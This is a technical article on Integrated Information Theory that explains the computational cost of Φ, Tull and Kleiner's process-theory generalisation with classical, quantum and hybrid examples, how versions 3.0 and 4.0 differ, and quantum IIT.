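A system of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty mechanisms and as many purviews. A split divides the m units of a mechanism and the p units of its purview between two groups. The order of the groups does not matter, and putting every unit in the same group separates nothing, so there are 2^(m+p−1) − 1 splits to try. When the mechanism and the purview are both the whole system, the number of splits is 2^(2n−1) − 1, as Krohn and Ostwald derive. This is 7 for two units and 524,287 for ten.

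The algorithm has to try all these splits for every mechanism and purview, once for causes and once for effects. It repeats this search for each of the 2ⁿ − 2 one-way cuts, and repeats the entire procedure for every subsystem with at least two units.

| Units | Mechanism and purview pairs | Splits of all pairs | One-way cuts | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 23 | 2 | 138 |
| 3 | 49 | 289 | 6 | 4,460 |
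| 5 | 961 | 28,321 | 30 | about 2.2 million |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 1.7 billion | 1,022 | about 6.1 trillion |

The middle columns describe the whole system in one direction of time, and the last column covers both directions, all the cuts and all the subsystems. For large systems, each extra unit multiplies the total by about 19.

The comparisons also become slower. A distribution over n bits has 2ⁿ entries, and the general method for finding the most efficient way to move probability between two such distributions takes time that grows like n × 2³ⁿ. Mayner and colleagues estimate that the full algorithm's running time grows like n × 53ⁿ, and they put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 units. Using 32 processor cores, they timed their software on rings of majority gates, which switch on when most of their inputs are on. Three gates took about a second, five took 16 seconds and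 seven took two and three-quarter hours. From five to seven gates, the time grew roughly 25-fold per extra gate.

Some shortcuts still give the exact answer. If signals cannot travel from every unit to every other, some one-way cut severs no connections, so Φ is zero and the software can skip that subsystem. Conditional independence makes effects faster to compute, because the distance between two effect repertoires is then the sum of the distances for the individual units. Cause repertoires don't factorise in this way, so they still need the slow method. Densely connected networks benefit least from these shortcuts.

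Other shortcuts are approximations. One is to check only the cuts that isolate the inputs or the outputs of a single unit, which reduces the number of cuts for n units from about 2ⁿ to 2n. This may miss the least damaging cut, so the result is an upper limit on Φ. For the ring of seven gates, this shortcut reduced the time to about 38 minutes.

Another approximation ignores concepts that a cut creates. Mayner and colleagues report that such concepts are rare in many types of system, but warn that the result may be too high or too low. With Kleiner and Tull's distance, this shortcut would be exact, because a concept that did not exist before the cut has a weight of zero.

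## Deriving the ingredients from a theory of physical processes

The six definitions don't specify how to cut a system, how to match its subsystems before and after the cut, or where the repertoires come from. Tull and Kleiner provide all three with one construction, which works for any physical theory expressible as a process theory. The physical theory must include a way to discard a system, a way to fill it with noise, a way to run a process backwards, and a distance between states.

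### Boxes and wires

A process theory consists of *objects*, which stand for kinds of physical system, and *processes*, which turn one system into another. In a diagram, each object is a wire and each process is a box, with its inputs at the bottom and its outputs at the top, so time runs up the page. Stacking a box g on top of a box f, with f's output wire running into g, gives the process "f, then g", written g ∘ f. Putting f and g side by side gives f ⊗ g, in which they act on separate systems without interacting. Two wires A and B side by side form the composite object A ⊗ B.

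A bare wire is the process that does nothing, and two crossing wires swap two systems. Empty space represents the trivial object I. Two diagrams that connect the same boxes in the same way show the same process, wherever the boxes sit on the page. This structure is called a symmetric monoidal category.

A box with no input is a *state*, a way of preparing a system, and a box with no output is an *effect*, something one might observe. If we put an effect on top of a state, no loose wires remain, and the result is a *scalar*. In the theories below, scalars are non-negative numbers, and this scalar is the probability of making that observation in that state.

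Every object also has a *discarding* effect, which throws the system away, and a *completely mixed state*, which supplies pure noise. Discarding is drawn as the electrical symbol for earth, and the completely mixed state is drawn as the same symbol upside down. Discarding a composite system is the same as discarding each part, and noise on a composite system is noise on each part. Discarding noise leaves an empty diagram, which stands for the number 1.

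Tull and Kleiner call a process *causal* if carrying it out and discarding the output is the same as discarding the input. They call it *co-causal* if it turns noise into noise. A theory has a *dagger* if every process f from A to B has a reverse f† from B to A. The dagger turns a diagram upside down, and applying it twice restores the original.

### Three theories

Tull and Kleiner use three examples, one classical, one quantum and one that contains both.

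| | Class | Quant | CStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | finite sets | finite-dimensional Hilbert spaces | finite-dimensional C*-algebras |
| Processes | tables of non-negative numbers | completely positive maps | completely positive maps |
| Discarding | sum over all outcomes | trace | trace |
| Completely mixed state | uniform distribution | identity matrix divided by the dimension | unit divided by its trace |
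| Causal processes | tables of probabilities | trace-preserving maps | trace-preserving maps |
| Dagger | f†(b, a) = f(a, b) | Hermitian adjoint | Hermitian adjoint |

In Class, a process from A to B assigns a number f(a, b) to each way of going from an element of A to an element of B. Processes in sequence combine by summing over the intermediate steps:

(g ∘ f)(a, c) = Σ f(a, b) · g(b, c), summed over every b in B.

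An OR gate is a process from two bits to one. It is causal because the output probabilities for each input add up to 1. It isn't co-causal, because two random inputs switch it on with probability 3/4. Its reverse takes "on" to the three inputs that could have produced it, each with a weight of 1. These weights add up to 3, so they are not probabilities. Class therefore has to include tables whose entries do not add up to 1 in order to contain this reverse process.

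In Quant, a state is a density matrix, which gives the probability of every outcome of every measurement. A completely positive map sends density matrices to density matrices, up to normalisation, even when it acts on only part of a larger system.

CStar combines the two. A finite-dimensional C*-algebra is, in effect, a set of block-diagonal matrices. The system is classical if every block has size one, so that a state is a list of probabilities, and quantum if there is a single block. A qubit together with a classical bit needs two blocks of size two, one for each value of the bit. Parzygnat and Buscemi (2022) use the same algebras in *Axioms for retrodiction* because measurements, preparations, classical random processes and quantum channels all become processes of one kind.

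### Systems, subsystems and cuts

In this setting, a *decomposition* of an object S is a pair of objects A and A′ with an isomorphism S ≅ A ⊗ A′, meaning a process from S to A ⊗ A′ that another process exactly undoes. Its diagram is a triangle with one wire entering and two leaving. Tull and Kleiner require the isomorphism to be causal and co-causal, and treat decompositions as the same if they differ only by reversible changes within A or A′.

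This is more permissive than choosing some of a system's units. We can describe the four states of the two-bit copying loop by the values of A and B, or by the value of A and the parity, which is 1 when the bits differ. Both descriptions are isomorphisms onto a pair of bits. In the first, each bit copies the other. In the second, the parity influences A but A does not influence the parity, because swapping two bits never changes whether they differ. With the one-way cuts and original distance rule of version 3.0, the loop has a Φ of 1 in the first description and 0 in the second.

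The process theory does not determine which description is the physical one, so each system comes with a *decomposition set* D that lists the allowed splits. A system is then a triple (S, D, T), where T is a causal process from S to itself that advances the state by one step.

To form a subsystem, we insert the present state of everything outside it into T and discard everything outside it from the output. In the three-unit network from earlier, with OR gates A and B and an XOR gate C, suppose B and C form the subsystem. When A is on, B becomes a TRUE gate and C becomes a NOT gate. States in Class can also be probability distributions. If A is on with probability 1/2, the same diagram averages over A's two values instead of fixing one.

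The simplest cut is symmetric and uses two copies of T side by side. To cut A from B and C, we give the first copy A's actual state, with noise in place of B and C, and keep only A's output. We give the second copy the actual states of B and C, with noise in place of A, and keep only the outputs of B and C.

With A on and B and C off, as before, each unit has the same probability of switching on under the version 3.0 cut as under the cut that Kleiner and Tull draw for this network. But in their diagram, B and C receive the same random bit, and each copies it because both are currently off, so they always switch on together. In version 3.0, every severed connection has its own source of noise, so B and C would switch on independently.

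### Reading the present forwards and backwards

To compute the effect repertoire of a mechanism M over a purview P, we insert the present state of M, insert noise everywhere else, apply T, and discard everything except P. With A as the mechanism and B and C as the purview, we insert "on" for A and noise for B and C. B will then certainly be on, and C will be equally likely to be on or off.

The cause repertoire is given by the same diagram with T† in place of T, multiplied by a number λ that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With A on, T† gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the three past states of B and C in which at least one was on. The total is 3/2, so λ is 2/3 and each of these states has a probability of 1/3, as in the earlier table. If A were off, the only possible past state would be the one with B and C both off. Its weight would be 1/2, so λ would be 2.

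The network's present state, with only A on, has no possible predecessor. Since B is off now, A and C must both have been off previously. Since C is also off now, B must have matched A, so it was off too. But A could not have switched on from that state. For the mechanism consisting of all three units, T† therefore gives every past state a weight of zero, leaving nothing to normalise. Tull and Kleiner allow for this by requiring a repertoire to be either a normalised state or zero, and they set φ to zero when the repertoire is zero.

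Splitting a repertoire means dividing the mechanism and the purview into two parts each and putting two smaller repertoires side by side. The algorithm then runs as before.

### The recipe

Tull and Kleiner write IIT(**C**) for the theory that results from applying this construction to a process theory **C**.

| Ingredient | Construction in IIT(C) |
|---|---|
| System | an object made of elements, S ≅ S₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Sₙ, with a causal process T |
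| Subsystem | T with the present state of the rest inserted and its output discarded |
| Cut | two copies of T, each with noise in place of the other part |
| Effect repertoire | mechanism's state and noise into T, then discard all but the purview |
| Cause repertoire | the same with T†, then normalise |
| Proto-experience | a normalised state of S with an intensity |

The general recipe omits the normalisation, but without it a gate such as OR does not meet the requirement for repertoires. If a theory has no dagger, the user can supply a reversed evolution T⁻ for each system instead.

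The recipe gives the published Φ of 1 for the copying loop because its cut is symmetric, but IIT(Class) is only a toy model of version 3.0. For example, it treats all pairs of distinct states as equally far apart, whereas version 3.0 counts how many units differ. IIT(Quant) is the quantum theory of Zanardi and colleagues.

IIT(CStar) contains both of these theories, along with systems that neither covers. Tull and Kleiner give no example of such a system, but one is easy to construct. Suppose a qubit and a classical bit form a loop: at each step, a measurement of the qubit sets the bit, and the bit's old value sets the qubit to 0 or 1. If the qubit is now in the state 0 or 1, the system behaves like the copying loop and each part has a concept. If somebody prepares the qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, its state makes 0 and 1 equally likely for both the bit's past and its future,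 so only the bit has a concept. Including version 3.0 itself in such a hybrid theory would require a substitute for copying, because quantum states do not allow copying.

### What the diagrams add

Several conditions that users of the set-based definition have to check now hold automatically. A cut changes T but not the object S, so the intact and cut systems have the same space of proto-experiences. The subsystems come from D, which also stays the same, so it is clear which subsystem before the cut corresponds to which one afterwards. Putting the completely mixed state alongside an experience of a subsystem is a standard way to count that experience as one of the whole system.

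The word "causal" also gains a physical meaning. Coecke, Gogioso and Selby (2017), in *The time-reverse of any causal theory is eternal noise*, start from the principle that a description of what happens here and now cannot depend on events in the future or too far away. The discarding condition expresses this principle. Suppose two distant laboratories each receive part of a shared system. To describe observations in the first laboratory, we discard the output of the second. If the second laboratory's process is causal, its box then disappears from the diagram, leaving only its discarded inputs, so the choice of process there cannot affect the first laboratory.

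The same reasoning applies to the two unconnected clocks that always agree. In IIT(**C**), their repertoires have to come from T, not from records of past readings, and T here consists of two separate boxes. We insert the first clock's reading into its box, insert noise into the other, and discard the first clock's output. Because the first box is causal, discarding its output is the same as discarding the reading, which leaves the second box with noise as its input. Splitting the clocks gives the same result, so φ is zero.

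A causal process doesn't always describe a cause in IIT's sense. For example, the process that discards its input and outputs noise is causal, but its input has no effect on its output. The causality condition rules out influence from the future but doesn't require any influence towards it, which is what φ measures.

The other gain is generality. *Categorical Theories of Consciousness*, a 2020 research proposal by Kleiner, Tull and colleagues, argues that a theory in this form becomes neutral about the underlying physics. They planned to write other theories of consciousness, including global workspace theory, in the same language to make them easier to compare. This neutrality has a limit, because the recipe works for any choice of D, including a physically meaningless one, as the parity example shows.

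### Which reverse is the right one?

Tull and Kleiner would like the repertoires to satisfy a set of axioms, but those axioms are still missing. The cause repertoire shows why they are difficult to choose.

They want it to be a process, and a process in Class has to respect averages. If A is equally likely to be on or off, its output must be halfway between the outputs for "on" and "off". The two possible rules give different results:

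| Past state of B and C | Average of the results for A on and A off | Apply T† to the mixture, then normalise |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Only B on | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Only C on | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Both on | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Tull and Kleiner's formula gives the last column, so it does not define a process on all the states of Class. Applying the formula only to definite states and taking averages for the rest solves this problem. They say their formula also defines a process in Quant, but this solution fails there because many different pairs of pure states have the same average.

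If a qubit decays from 1 to 0 with probability 1/2 at each step and is now in state 0, the formula gives a probability of 1/3 that it was in state 1 before. If it is now in state 1, the probability is 1, so the average over the two states is 2/3. The two equal superpositions of 0 and 1, which differ only in sign, have the same average state as states 0 and 1, but the formula gives 1/2 for each superposition.

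The problem matters when the parts of a mechanism are correlated or entangled. To split such a mechanism, the recipe has to apply a smaller repertoire to each half of a joint state, and only genuine processes can be applied that way.

One could solve this by normalising only at the end, after combining the two halves. Selby, Stasinou and colleagues (2022), in *Time symmetry in quantum theories and beyond*, describe a theory that suits this approach. They treat two quantum processes as the same if they differ only by a positive factor, so T† is an ordinary process and λ is just a choice of scale. The alternative is to use Bayes' rule as the reverse. This always gives a process, and its quantum counterpart is the Petz recovery map:

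R(σ) = α^½ E†( E(α)^−½ σ E(α)^−½ ) α^½.

Here E is the forward process, σ is the present state and α is the *prior*, a description of the past before taking the present into account. With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives the middle column of the table, and normalising at the end gives the last column. Both approaches seem reasonable, and they agree whenever A is definitely on or definitely off.

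Parzygnat and Buscemi propose seven axioms for any rule that infers the past from the present:

1. The rule produces a valid process.
2. It takes the predicted state back to the prior.
3. It leaves the process that does nothing unchanged.
4. It turns a reversible process into its inverse.
5. Applying it twice restores the original process.
6. The reverse of two successive processes is the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first.
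7. The reverse of two independent processes side by side is their two reverses side by side.

Of the many quantum candidates they examined, only the Petz map satisfies all seven. It is still unknown whether any other rule does. *Bayesian inference and retrodiction for faithful states on von Neumann algebras* (Karmakar and Parzygnat, 2026) extends the Petz map's properties to infinite-dimensional systems and states a precise conjecture that the map is unique.

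A proof would not settle the matter for IIT, because the rule still needs a prior. Parzygnat and Buscemi point out that earlier proposals for reversing a process without a prior often contained a hidden uniform prior. Tull and Kleiner's recipe also contains one. Suppose we instead use the distribution that the three-unit network reaches one step after complete noise. If A is on, the probabilities that only B was on, only C was on, or both were on then change from 1/3 each to 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7.

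There is good reason to prefer the uniform prior in IIT, since a prior based on the network's actual history would bring back the problem of the two clocks. The clocks' past readings would be correlated in that prior, so one clock's reading would appear to constrain the other's past.

But starting from noise at every step conflicts with the sixth axiom, which requires carrying the prior forward. Suppose A and B are on now and C is off. If we start from noise two steps ago, five states could have led here, each with a probability of 1/5. If we instead go back one step at a time and start from fresh noise each time, the first step gives three states with a probability of 1/3 each. One of them, with only C on, has no predecessor, so a third of the probability cannot be traced back to any state two steps ago. The causes over two steps therefore cannot be assembled from the causes over one step,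 which is awkward for a theory meant to compare time steps of different lengths. Anyone writing axioms for a cause repertoire would have to give up this kind of composition or justify a different prior.

### Theories without a direction of time

The cause repertoire is the effect repertoire run backwards, so a theory with no direction of time might not need both. *Generalised Process Theories* (Selby, Stasinou et al., 2025) describes such *time-neutral* theories. In these theories, a process is a dot whose wires are neither inputs nor outputs, and any two wires of the same type can be joined. An ordinary process theory can imitate this if it has two processes called a cup and a cap, which are bent wires that join two inputs or two outputs.

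Class, Quant and CStar all have cups and caps. The cup for a bit is the state that gives a weight of 1 to each of "both off" and "both on". In these cases, the arrow of time in IIT(**C**) therefore comes from the requirement that T be causal, not from the process theory.

If that requirement applied to every process, Φ would always be zero. Selby and colleagues proved in 2022 that a time-neutral theory in which every process is causal has exactly one process between any two systems. The only causal effect on a system is discarding it, and turning the diagrams upside down shows that the only state is noise. The cup must then be two separate pieces of noise, and the cap two separate acts of discarding. But a wire bent up and down again equals a straight wire, so even the process that does nothing must discard its input and then output noise. Every other process must do the same, so all repertoires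 would be noise.

It is more useful to keep the larger theory and ask when T itself can be reversed. T† is causal exactly when T maps noise to noise. The copying loop meets this condition, but the three-unit network does not. When T† is causal, we can treat it as the evolution of another system, with the original system's causes and effects swapped. The integration level of the system as a whole in IIT(**C**) is the same in both directions.

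This symmetry does not generally extend to subsystems. The recipe fixes the units outside a subsystem at their present values at the start of a step and discards them at the end. If we reverse this diagram, those units are fixed at the end and free at the start, which is not how the recipe would form a subsystem of the reversed system. The direction of time could therefore affect which subsystem is the major complex, even when T is reversible.

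A time-neutral version of the recipe would still distinguish causes from effects. One step of evolution would be a dot with two wires for each unit, one for its earlier state and one for its later. To find an effect, we would attach the mechanism's state to the earlier wires and look at the later ones, and to find a cause we would do the opposite. The diagram would also let us attach one part of the mechanism to an earlier wire and another part to a later one. IIT excludes this because it evaluates a mechanism at a single present moment. The distinction between cause and effect would therefore depend on that choice of moment rather than on the direction of the boxes.

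*Generalised Process Theories* also sketches partly neutral theories, in which vertical wires have a direction in time and horizontal wires do not. Relations between parts at the same moment need no inputs or outputs, so these theories might suit the version of IIT that Barrett and colleagues suggested, which would use only the structure of the present state.

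## Recovering the published versions of the theory

Tull and Kleiner say in their introduction that classical probability "essentially yields" version 3.0 of IIT. But version 3.0 adds several things to the toy model IIT(Class), and these can change Φ a great deal. For one network of three units, IIT(Class) gives a positive Φ and version 3.0 gives zero.

### What IIT(Class) leaves out

| | IIT(Class) | Version 3.0 |
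|---|---|---|
| Evolution | any table of probabilities | units' next states independent, given the present state |
| Cut | symmetric | one-way, with separate noise for each unit |
| Repertoires | one calculation for the whole mechanism and purview | products of repertoires for single units |
| Distance between two states | 1 if they differ at all | number of units that differ |

The first row is conditional independence. Class allows an evolution in which two units both take the value of a single coin toss, so each is random but they always agree. Version 3.0 excludes this. Albantakis and colleagues say the requirement amounts to assuming that the units are physical things that one can observe and manipulate independently. On this view, a model in which two units agree for no visible reason is incomplete, and whatever makes them agree should be a unit too.

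The third row depends on the first, because multiplying the units' separate probabilities removes any correlation between them. In the coin toss example, the two units always match, but the product would make all four combinations equally likely.

Multiplication also changes the repertoires of networks that do satisfy conditional independence. In the earlier three-unit network, A and B are OR gates, C is an XOR gate, and only A is on. Suppose the mechanism is A and B together and the purview is B's past state. B is off now, so C must have been off. A is on now, so B or C must have been on, which leaves only B. The plain recipe therefore gives a probability of 1 that B was on.

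Version 3.0 calculates the probabilities for A and B separately, treating C as random each time. If B was on, A is certain to be on now, and if B was off, the probability is 1/2. B is off now with probability 1/4 in either case. The products are 1/4 and 1/8, which normalise to 2/3 and 1/3, so version 3.0 assigns a probability of only 2/3 to B having been on. This in effect gives A and B their own copies of C, and one copy can be on while the other is off. Tononi's group called these copies "virtual elements".

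Albantakis and colleagues explain that version 3.0 discards this valid deduction to isolate what the mechanism itself contributes, and to discount correlations that come from other units feeding several targets at once. An example on the effect side makes this choice easier to accept. If A is on, C's next state will be the opposite of B's present state. A's own next state also depends on B, so A and C cannot both be off at the next step. The plain recipe counts this as an effect of A on the pair, with a φ of 1/4. This equals the φ of A's effect on B alone, so A has no unique core effect. In version 3.0, A and C receive separate noise in place of B, which removes the correlation and reduces φ for the pair to zero, leaving B as A's core effect.

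The last row of the table comes from the earth mover's distance, which version 3.0 uses to measure how much probability has to move and how far. To obtain this distance, Tull and Kleiner replace Class with Class_m, a process theory in which every object has distances between its states and the distances for separate units add up. Oizumi and colleagues chose this measure because it should matter to a system whether one or two of its units differ.

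The choice of distance matters more for large purviews. Suppose a mechanism fixes the state of n bits completely and a split makes all their states equally likely. On average half the bits then have the wrong value, so the earth mover's distance is n/2. In Class the distance is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is always below 1. Fixing ten bits instead of one therefore multiplies the earth mover's distance by ten, but only about doubles the distance in Class.

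### Copying and comparing

In a process theory, products of repertoires require two extra processes. *Copying* takes a state a to the pair (a, a), or to as many copies as required. *Comparison* takes (a, a) back to a, and gives a weight of zero to any pair whose members differ.

With copying, we can write conditional independence as a single equation:

T = (T₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Tₙ) ∘ copy.

Tᵢ is the process that determines the next state of unit i from the present state of the whole system. The equation means that copying the present state n times and giving one copy to each unit's process loses nothing. The effect repertoire works similarly, with a copy of the mechanism's state for each unit in the purview. For the cause repertoire, each unit of the mechanism gives its own distribution over the purview's past, and comparison merges these distributions. Comparison multiplies the probabilities of two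 independent distributions state by state, which produced the 1/4 and 1/8 above.

A one-way cut needs copying too. Suppose we cut the influence of part X on part Y but leave Y's influence on X. The next state of X depends on the actual states of both parts, and the next state of Y depends on Y's actual state, with noise in place of X. Y's state is used twice, so it must be copied. In a symmetric cut, each part's state contributes only to that part's own future. Nothing needs copying, so the general recipe can use symmetric cuts in any process theory.

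By the no-cloning theorem, no quantum process copies every state. Some process takes a qubit in state 0 to two qubits in state 0, and likewise for state 1, but it takes an equal superposition of 0 and 1 to an entangled pair, not to two separate superpositions. Choosing a different pair of perfectly distinguishable states to copy gives a different process, and no pair is special. A classical bit has only one such pair, so it has a standard way to copy.

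Version 3.0 therefore has no direct quantum counterpart, although IIT(Class) does. Tull and Kleiner suggest that a weaker process called a *leak* might replace copying in systems that are partly quantum and partly classical. A leak sends some information about a system elsewhere without disturbing it. A classical bit can leak its whole value but an isolated qubit can leak nothing, so for a qubit together with a bit, the leak would copy only the bit. Tull and Kleiner leave the construction to future work.

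### A register that only feeds forwards

The choice of cut determines one of IIT's best-known conclusions, that a system in which signals travel only forwards is not conscious. A register of three bits, A, B and C, can show this. At each step, A takes a random value, B copies A, and C copies B. In this example, all three bits are currently on.

A affects B but has no cause within the register, because its value comes from noise. C has a cause but no effect. Only B has both, since we can infer from B's state that A was on one step ago and that C will be on one step from now. As in the two-bit loop, the cause and effect repertoires each lie 1/2 from even odds, so B's concept has a φ of 1/2. Larger mechanisms add nothing to what their units fix separately, so the register has only this one concept.

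The next table shows how cutting the register affects that concept. The first column of distances uses Kleiner and Tull's formula, and the second uses the original rule of version 3.0, which moves a destroyed concept to the null concept.

| Cut | Links severed | What B loses | Kleiner and Tull's formula | Original rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, from C to A and B | none | nothing | 0 | 0 |
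| Symmetric, A from B and C | A to B | its cause | 1/2 × (1/2 + 0) = 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Symmetric, C from A and B | B to C | its effect | 1/2 × (0 + 1/2) = 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Symmetric, B from A and C | both | both | 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 | 1/2 |

C sends nothing to A or B, so a one-way cut in that direction severs no link and changes no concept. The least damaging one-way cut therefore changes nothing, and Φ = 0. There are only three symmetric cuts, and each severs at least one working link. The least damaging one gives Φ = 1/4 by Kleiner and Tull's formula, or 1/2 by the original rule.

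The algorithm must also check the smaller subsystems, but none of them has a concept. B has no cause without A and no effect without C, and A and C are unconnected without B. With symmetric cuts, the whole register is therefore the major complex, and a theory built on those cuts implies that the register is conscious.

The zero for one-way cuts holds for every feed-forward network. No connection leads out of the set formed by a unit and all the units its signals can eventually reach. If some unit lies outside this set, a one-way cut of the connections from the set to the rest of the network severs nothing. The argument fails only for networks in which every unit can reach every other. Symmetric cuts don't guarantee a zero for feed-forward networks. A chain of just two units still has a Φ of zero under symmetric cuts, but this results from its concepts rather than the cut, since neither unit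 has both a cause and an effect. The detector that drives an output unit, which Oizumi and colleagues use to illustrate the conclusion, therefore gives zero under either kind of cut and doesn't show the difference between them.

If we replace the noise in the register by making A copy C, the three bits form a loop. Under Kleiner and Tull's formula, Φ then rises from 0 to 1/2 with one-way cuts, and from 1/4 to 1 with symmetric cuts. Feedback increases Φ with both kinds of cut, but it is a precondition for consciousness only with one-way cuts.

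Oizumi and colleagues use an analogy to justify cutting in one direction. An employee who transcribes recordings of board meetings is affected by the board, but if he cannot reply, he is not really a member of it. Neither is someone who prints the agenda but never hears back from the board. In the register, C is like the transcriber because it receives signals but sends none back, and A is like the printer because it sends signals but receives none back. Without A and C, B has nothing to be integrated with.

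This argument is reasonable if one accepts that a system exists only for itself, but it supports a particular choice of cut, which the generalised definition leaves open. The claim that feed-forward systems have no consciousness is a result about version 3.0, and extending it to another physical theory requires finding a one-way cut in that theory.

### How version 4.0 differs

Version 4.0 keeps the one-way cuts and the unit-by-unit products, and changes most of what follows. It no longer uses the earth mover's distance. For a system in state s and a possible next state t, Albantakis and colleagues define the *intrinsic information* as

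ii(s, t) = p(t | s) × log₂( p(t | s) / p(t) ),

where p(t) is the probability of t when all present states are equally likely. The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability of t above chance. The factor in front, which they call selectivity, penalises a system for spreading its influence over many outcomes. The system "specifies" the one state t for which the product is greatest. A similar formula picks out a past state. To measure integration, they put the probability of the same state after a cut in place of p(t). This is a form of the *intrinsic difference*, a measure they adopt because it alone satisfies three properties that they draw from the postulates.

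In the two-bit loop with A on and B off, the next state is certain and its chance probability is 1/4, so the intrinsic information is log₂ 4 = 2 "ibits", the unit for these quantities. The mechanism A fixes B's next state, which gives 1 × log₂ 2 = 1. If we add A to the purview, each possible outcome for the pair has a probability of 1/2 against a chance probability of 1/4, so the value falls to 1/2. In version 3.0, this larger purview fails because a split can remove the extra unit without loss. Version 4.0 does not allow that split, since every split must divide the mechanism or sever it from the purview completely, but the selectivity factor still rules out the larger purview.

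Version 4.0 selects the complex before it computes any concepts. It scores each candidate as a single unit by its *system integrated information*, φ_s. It then computes the concepts, now called *distinctions*, only for the complex, and discards any whose cause or effect conflicts with the state that the system as a whole specifies.

A cut may now split the system into more than two parts. To choose the weakest cut, Albantakis and colleagues divide the loss from each cut by the number of connections it could affect, so that cutting off a single unit is not automatically the weakest. φ_s is the chosen cut's loss before this division. In the loop, severing one link loses 1 ibit and severing both loses 2, so the ratios are equal. The tie is resolved by taking the larger loss, so φ_s = 2.

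The direction of the cut matters even more in version 4.0 than in version 3.0, because φ_s does not depend on distinctions. For example, the first two units of the register, taken alone, are a random unit A and a unit B that copies it. In version 3.0 this pair has no concept and scores zero with any cut. In version 4.0 its φ_s would be 1/2 with a symmetric cut, and only the one-way cuts bring it to zero.

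Finally, version 4.0 adds *relations*. Distinctions are related if their causes or effects include the same unit in the same state. For example, one distinction might concern B being on, and another B and C both being on. To measure a relation, each distinction's φ is divided equally among the units in its cause and effect. The relation's value is the smallest of these shares, multiplied by the number of units that all the distinctions have in common. A distinction can also be related to itself if its cause and effect overlap.

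The loop has two distinctions worth 1 ibit each. A's cause and effect both concern B being on, and B's both concern A being off, so each distinction also has a relation to itself, worth 1 ibit. Φ is the sum of these four values, 4 ibits. Albantakis and colleagues report a Φ of 7.65 ibits for a larger system, a ring of six units with one unit on, in which each unit copies its neighbour correctly about 98% of the time. This is the sum of six distinctions worth about 0.956 ibits each and four relations worth half as much each. There would be six relations if all the units were in the same state, but the unit that is on eliminates two of them.

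### Which changes fit the generalised definition

*Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) treats versions 3.0 and 4.0 as variations on one idea: both compare a full system with a partial one, and they differ mainly in how they define the partial system and the difference. This is true of each single comparison, but the two versions also combine their comparisons differently. Kleiner and Tull's algorithm fixes how comparisons combine, so new ingredients alone would not let it run version 4.0.

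| Feature of version 4.0 | Ingredient or algorithm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic difference | ingredient | distances need not be symmetric |
| Cuts into several parts | ingredient | decompositions can form any set |
| Dividing by the number of connections | algorithm | Kleiner and Tull minimise the distance itself |
| Complex chosen by φ_s | algorithm | they compare Q-shapes, so concepts come first |
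| Discarding conflicting distinctions | algorithm | they compute each concept separately |
| Relations | algorithm | a Q-shape has one place for each mechanism |
| Φ as a sum | algorithm | their Φ is the integration level of the major complex |

Even the first row needs some work. A proto-experience would have to record which state the mechanism specifies as well as the probabilities. A cut can also raise the probability of that state, which makes the difference negative. Kleiner and Tull's distances cannot be negative, so one would have to count such cases as zero.

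The last row is the hardest to work around. In Kleiner and Tull's definition, the number that selects the major complex is also the quantity of consciousness. Version 4.0 uses φ_s to select the complex and Φ to measure the quantity of consciousness, and the two can differ widely. Albantakis and colleagues describe two networks of three units that both have a φ_s of 2, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64. Among their networks of six units, the ring has a Φ of 7.65 and a more richly connected lattice has a Φ of 6,747. The lattice has 24 distinctions and more than 600,000 relations.

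The old definition puts almost no conditions on a decomposition, so some of the other features can be forced into it. Somebody could find the weakest cut beforehand by version 4.0's rule, then define the decomposition so that every split gives the result of that cut. The generalised algorithm would then return the right number, but only because the weakest cut had already been found outside it. Separating the ingredients from the algorithm is useful only if the ingredients describe the physical system and do not contain the answer.

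A proper generalisation of version 4.0 would need a new definition, and it would face an obstacle that version 3.0 did not present, because version 4.0 counts elementary units. Kleiner and Tull could drop the assumption that systems consist of such units because their algorithm does not count them. Version 4.0 divides by the number of connections and shares out a distinction's φ among the units of its cause and effect. These numbers would not exist for a system that can be divided but has no smallest parts, so one would first need another way to measure the size of a part and of an overlap.

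Nobody appears to have published a general version of 4.0 in Kleiner and Tull's sense. The intrinsic difference has a quantum form, but this extends the measure to only one more theory and does not separate the algorithm from its ingredients. This leaves a gap in the defence of the current theory. Albantakis and colleagues raise the worry that a finite set of discrete units may be incompatible with current physics, and they cite Kleiner and Tull's paper among the replies. But that paper generalises version 3.0, and its results do not automatically carry over to 4.0, whose algorithm has different steps.

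The measure has also changed since 2023. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) uses a revised form of intrinsic information, which is the smaller of two quantities, specification and differentiation. Specification is how far the system raises the probability of the state it specifies. Differentiation is how surprising that state would be, and it is zero when the state is certain. A deterministic system can therefore be very sensitive to cuts and still have no intrinsic information about its future. This applies to the two-bit loop and to the rings for which Mayeux proved that Φ grows into the millions.

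## Applying the definition to quantum systems

Kleiner and Tull present an existing quantum version of IIT as a special case of their general definition. In *Quantum Integrated Information Theory*, Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti (2018) rebuilt the version 3.0 algorithm for networks of quantum systems. They wanted a tool for studying quantum information, and were not trying to explain consciousness or suggest that quantum effects in the brain are involved in it. Just as physicists sort matter into phases such as solid and liquid, they might sort quantum networks by how fast Φ grows as units are added. Zanardi and colleagues also say that their quantum extension differs from the classical theory in essential ways and may not be the only possible one.

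### Qubits and what can happen to them

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its states include |0⟩, |1⟩ and every superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ with |a|² + |b|² = 1. Measuring a superposition gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². A density matrix is a more general description. Its diagonal entries are these two probabilities, and its off-diagonal entries distinguish a superposition from a qubit that is in one state or the other without anyone knowing which. A state is *pure* if it involves no such ignorance, and *mixed* otherwise. Complete noise, written ω, has 1/2 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere.

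Two qubits are *entangled* if their joint state cannot be described as a mixture of cases in which each qubit has its own state. The standard example is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. This joint state is pure, so it fully specifies the pair, but the state of each qubit alone is maximally mixed. This cannot happen with definite classical states, because if we know the state of a pair of bits, we know the state of each bit.

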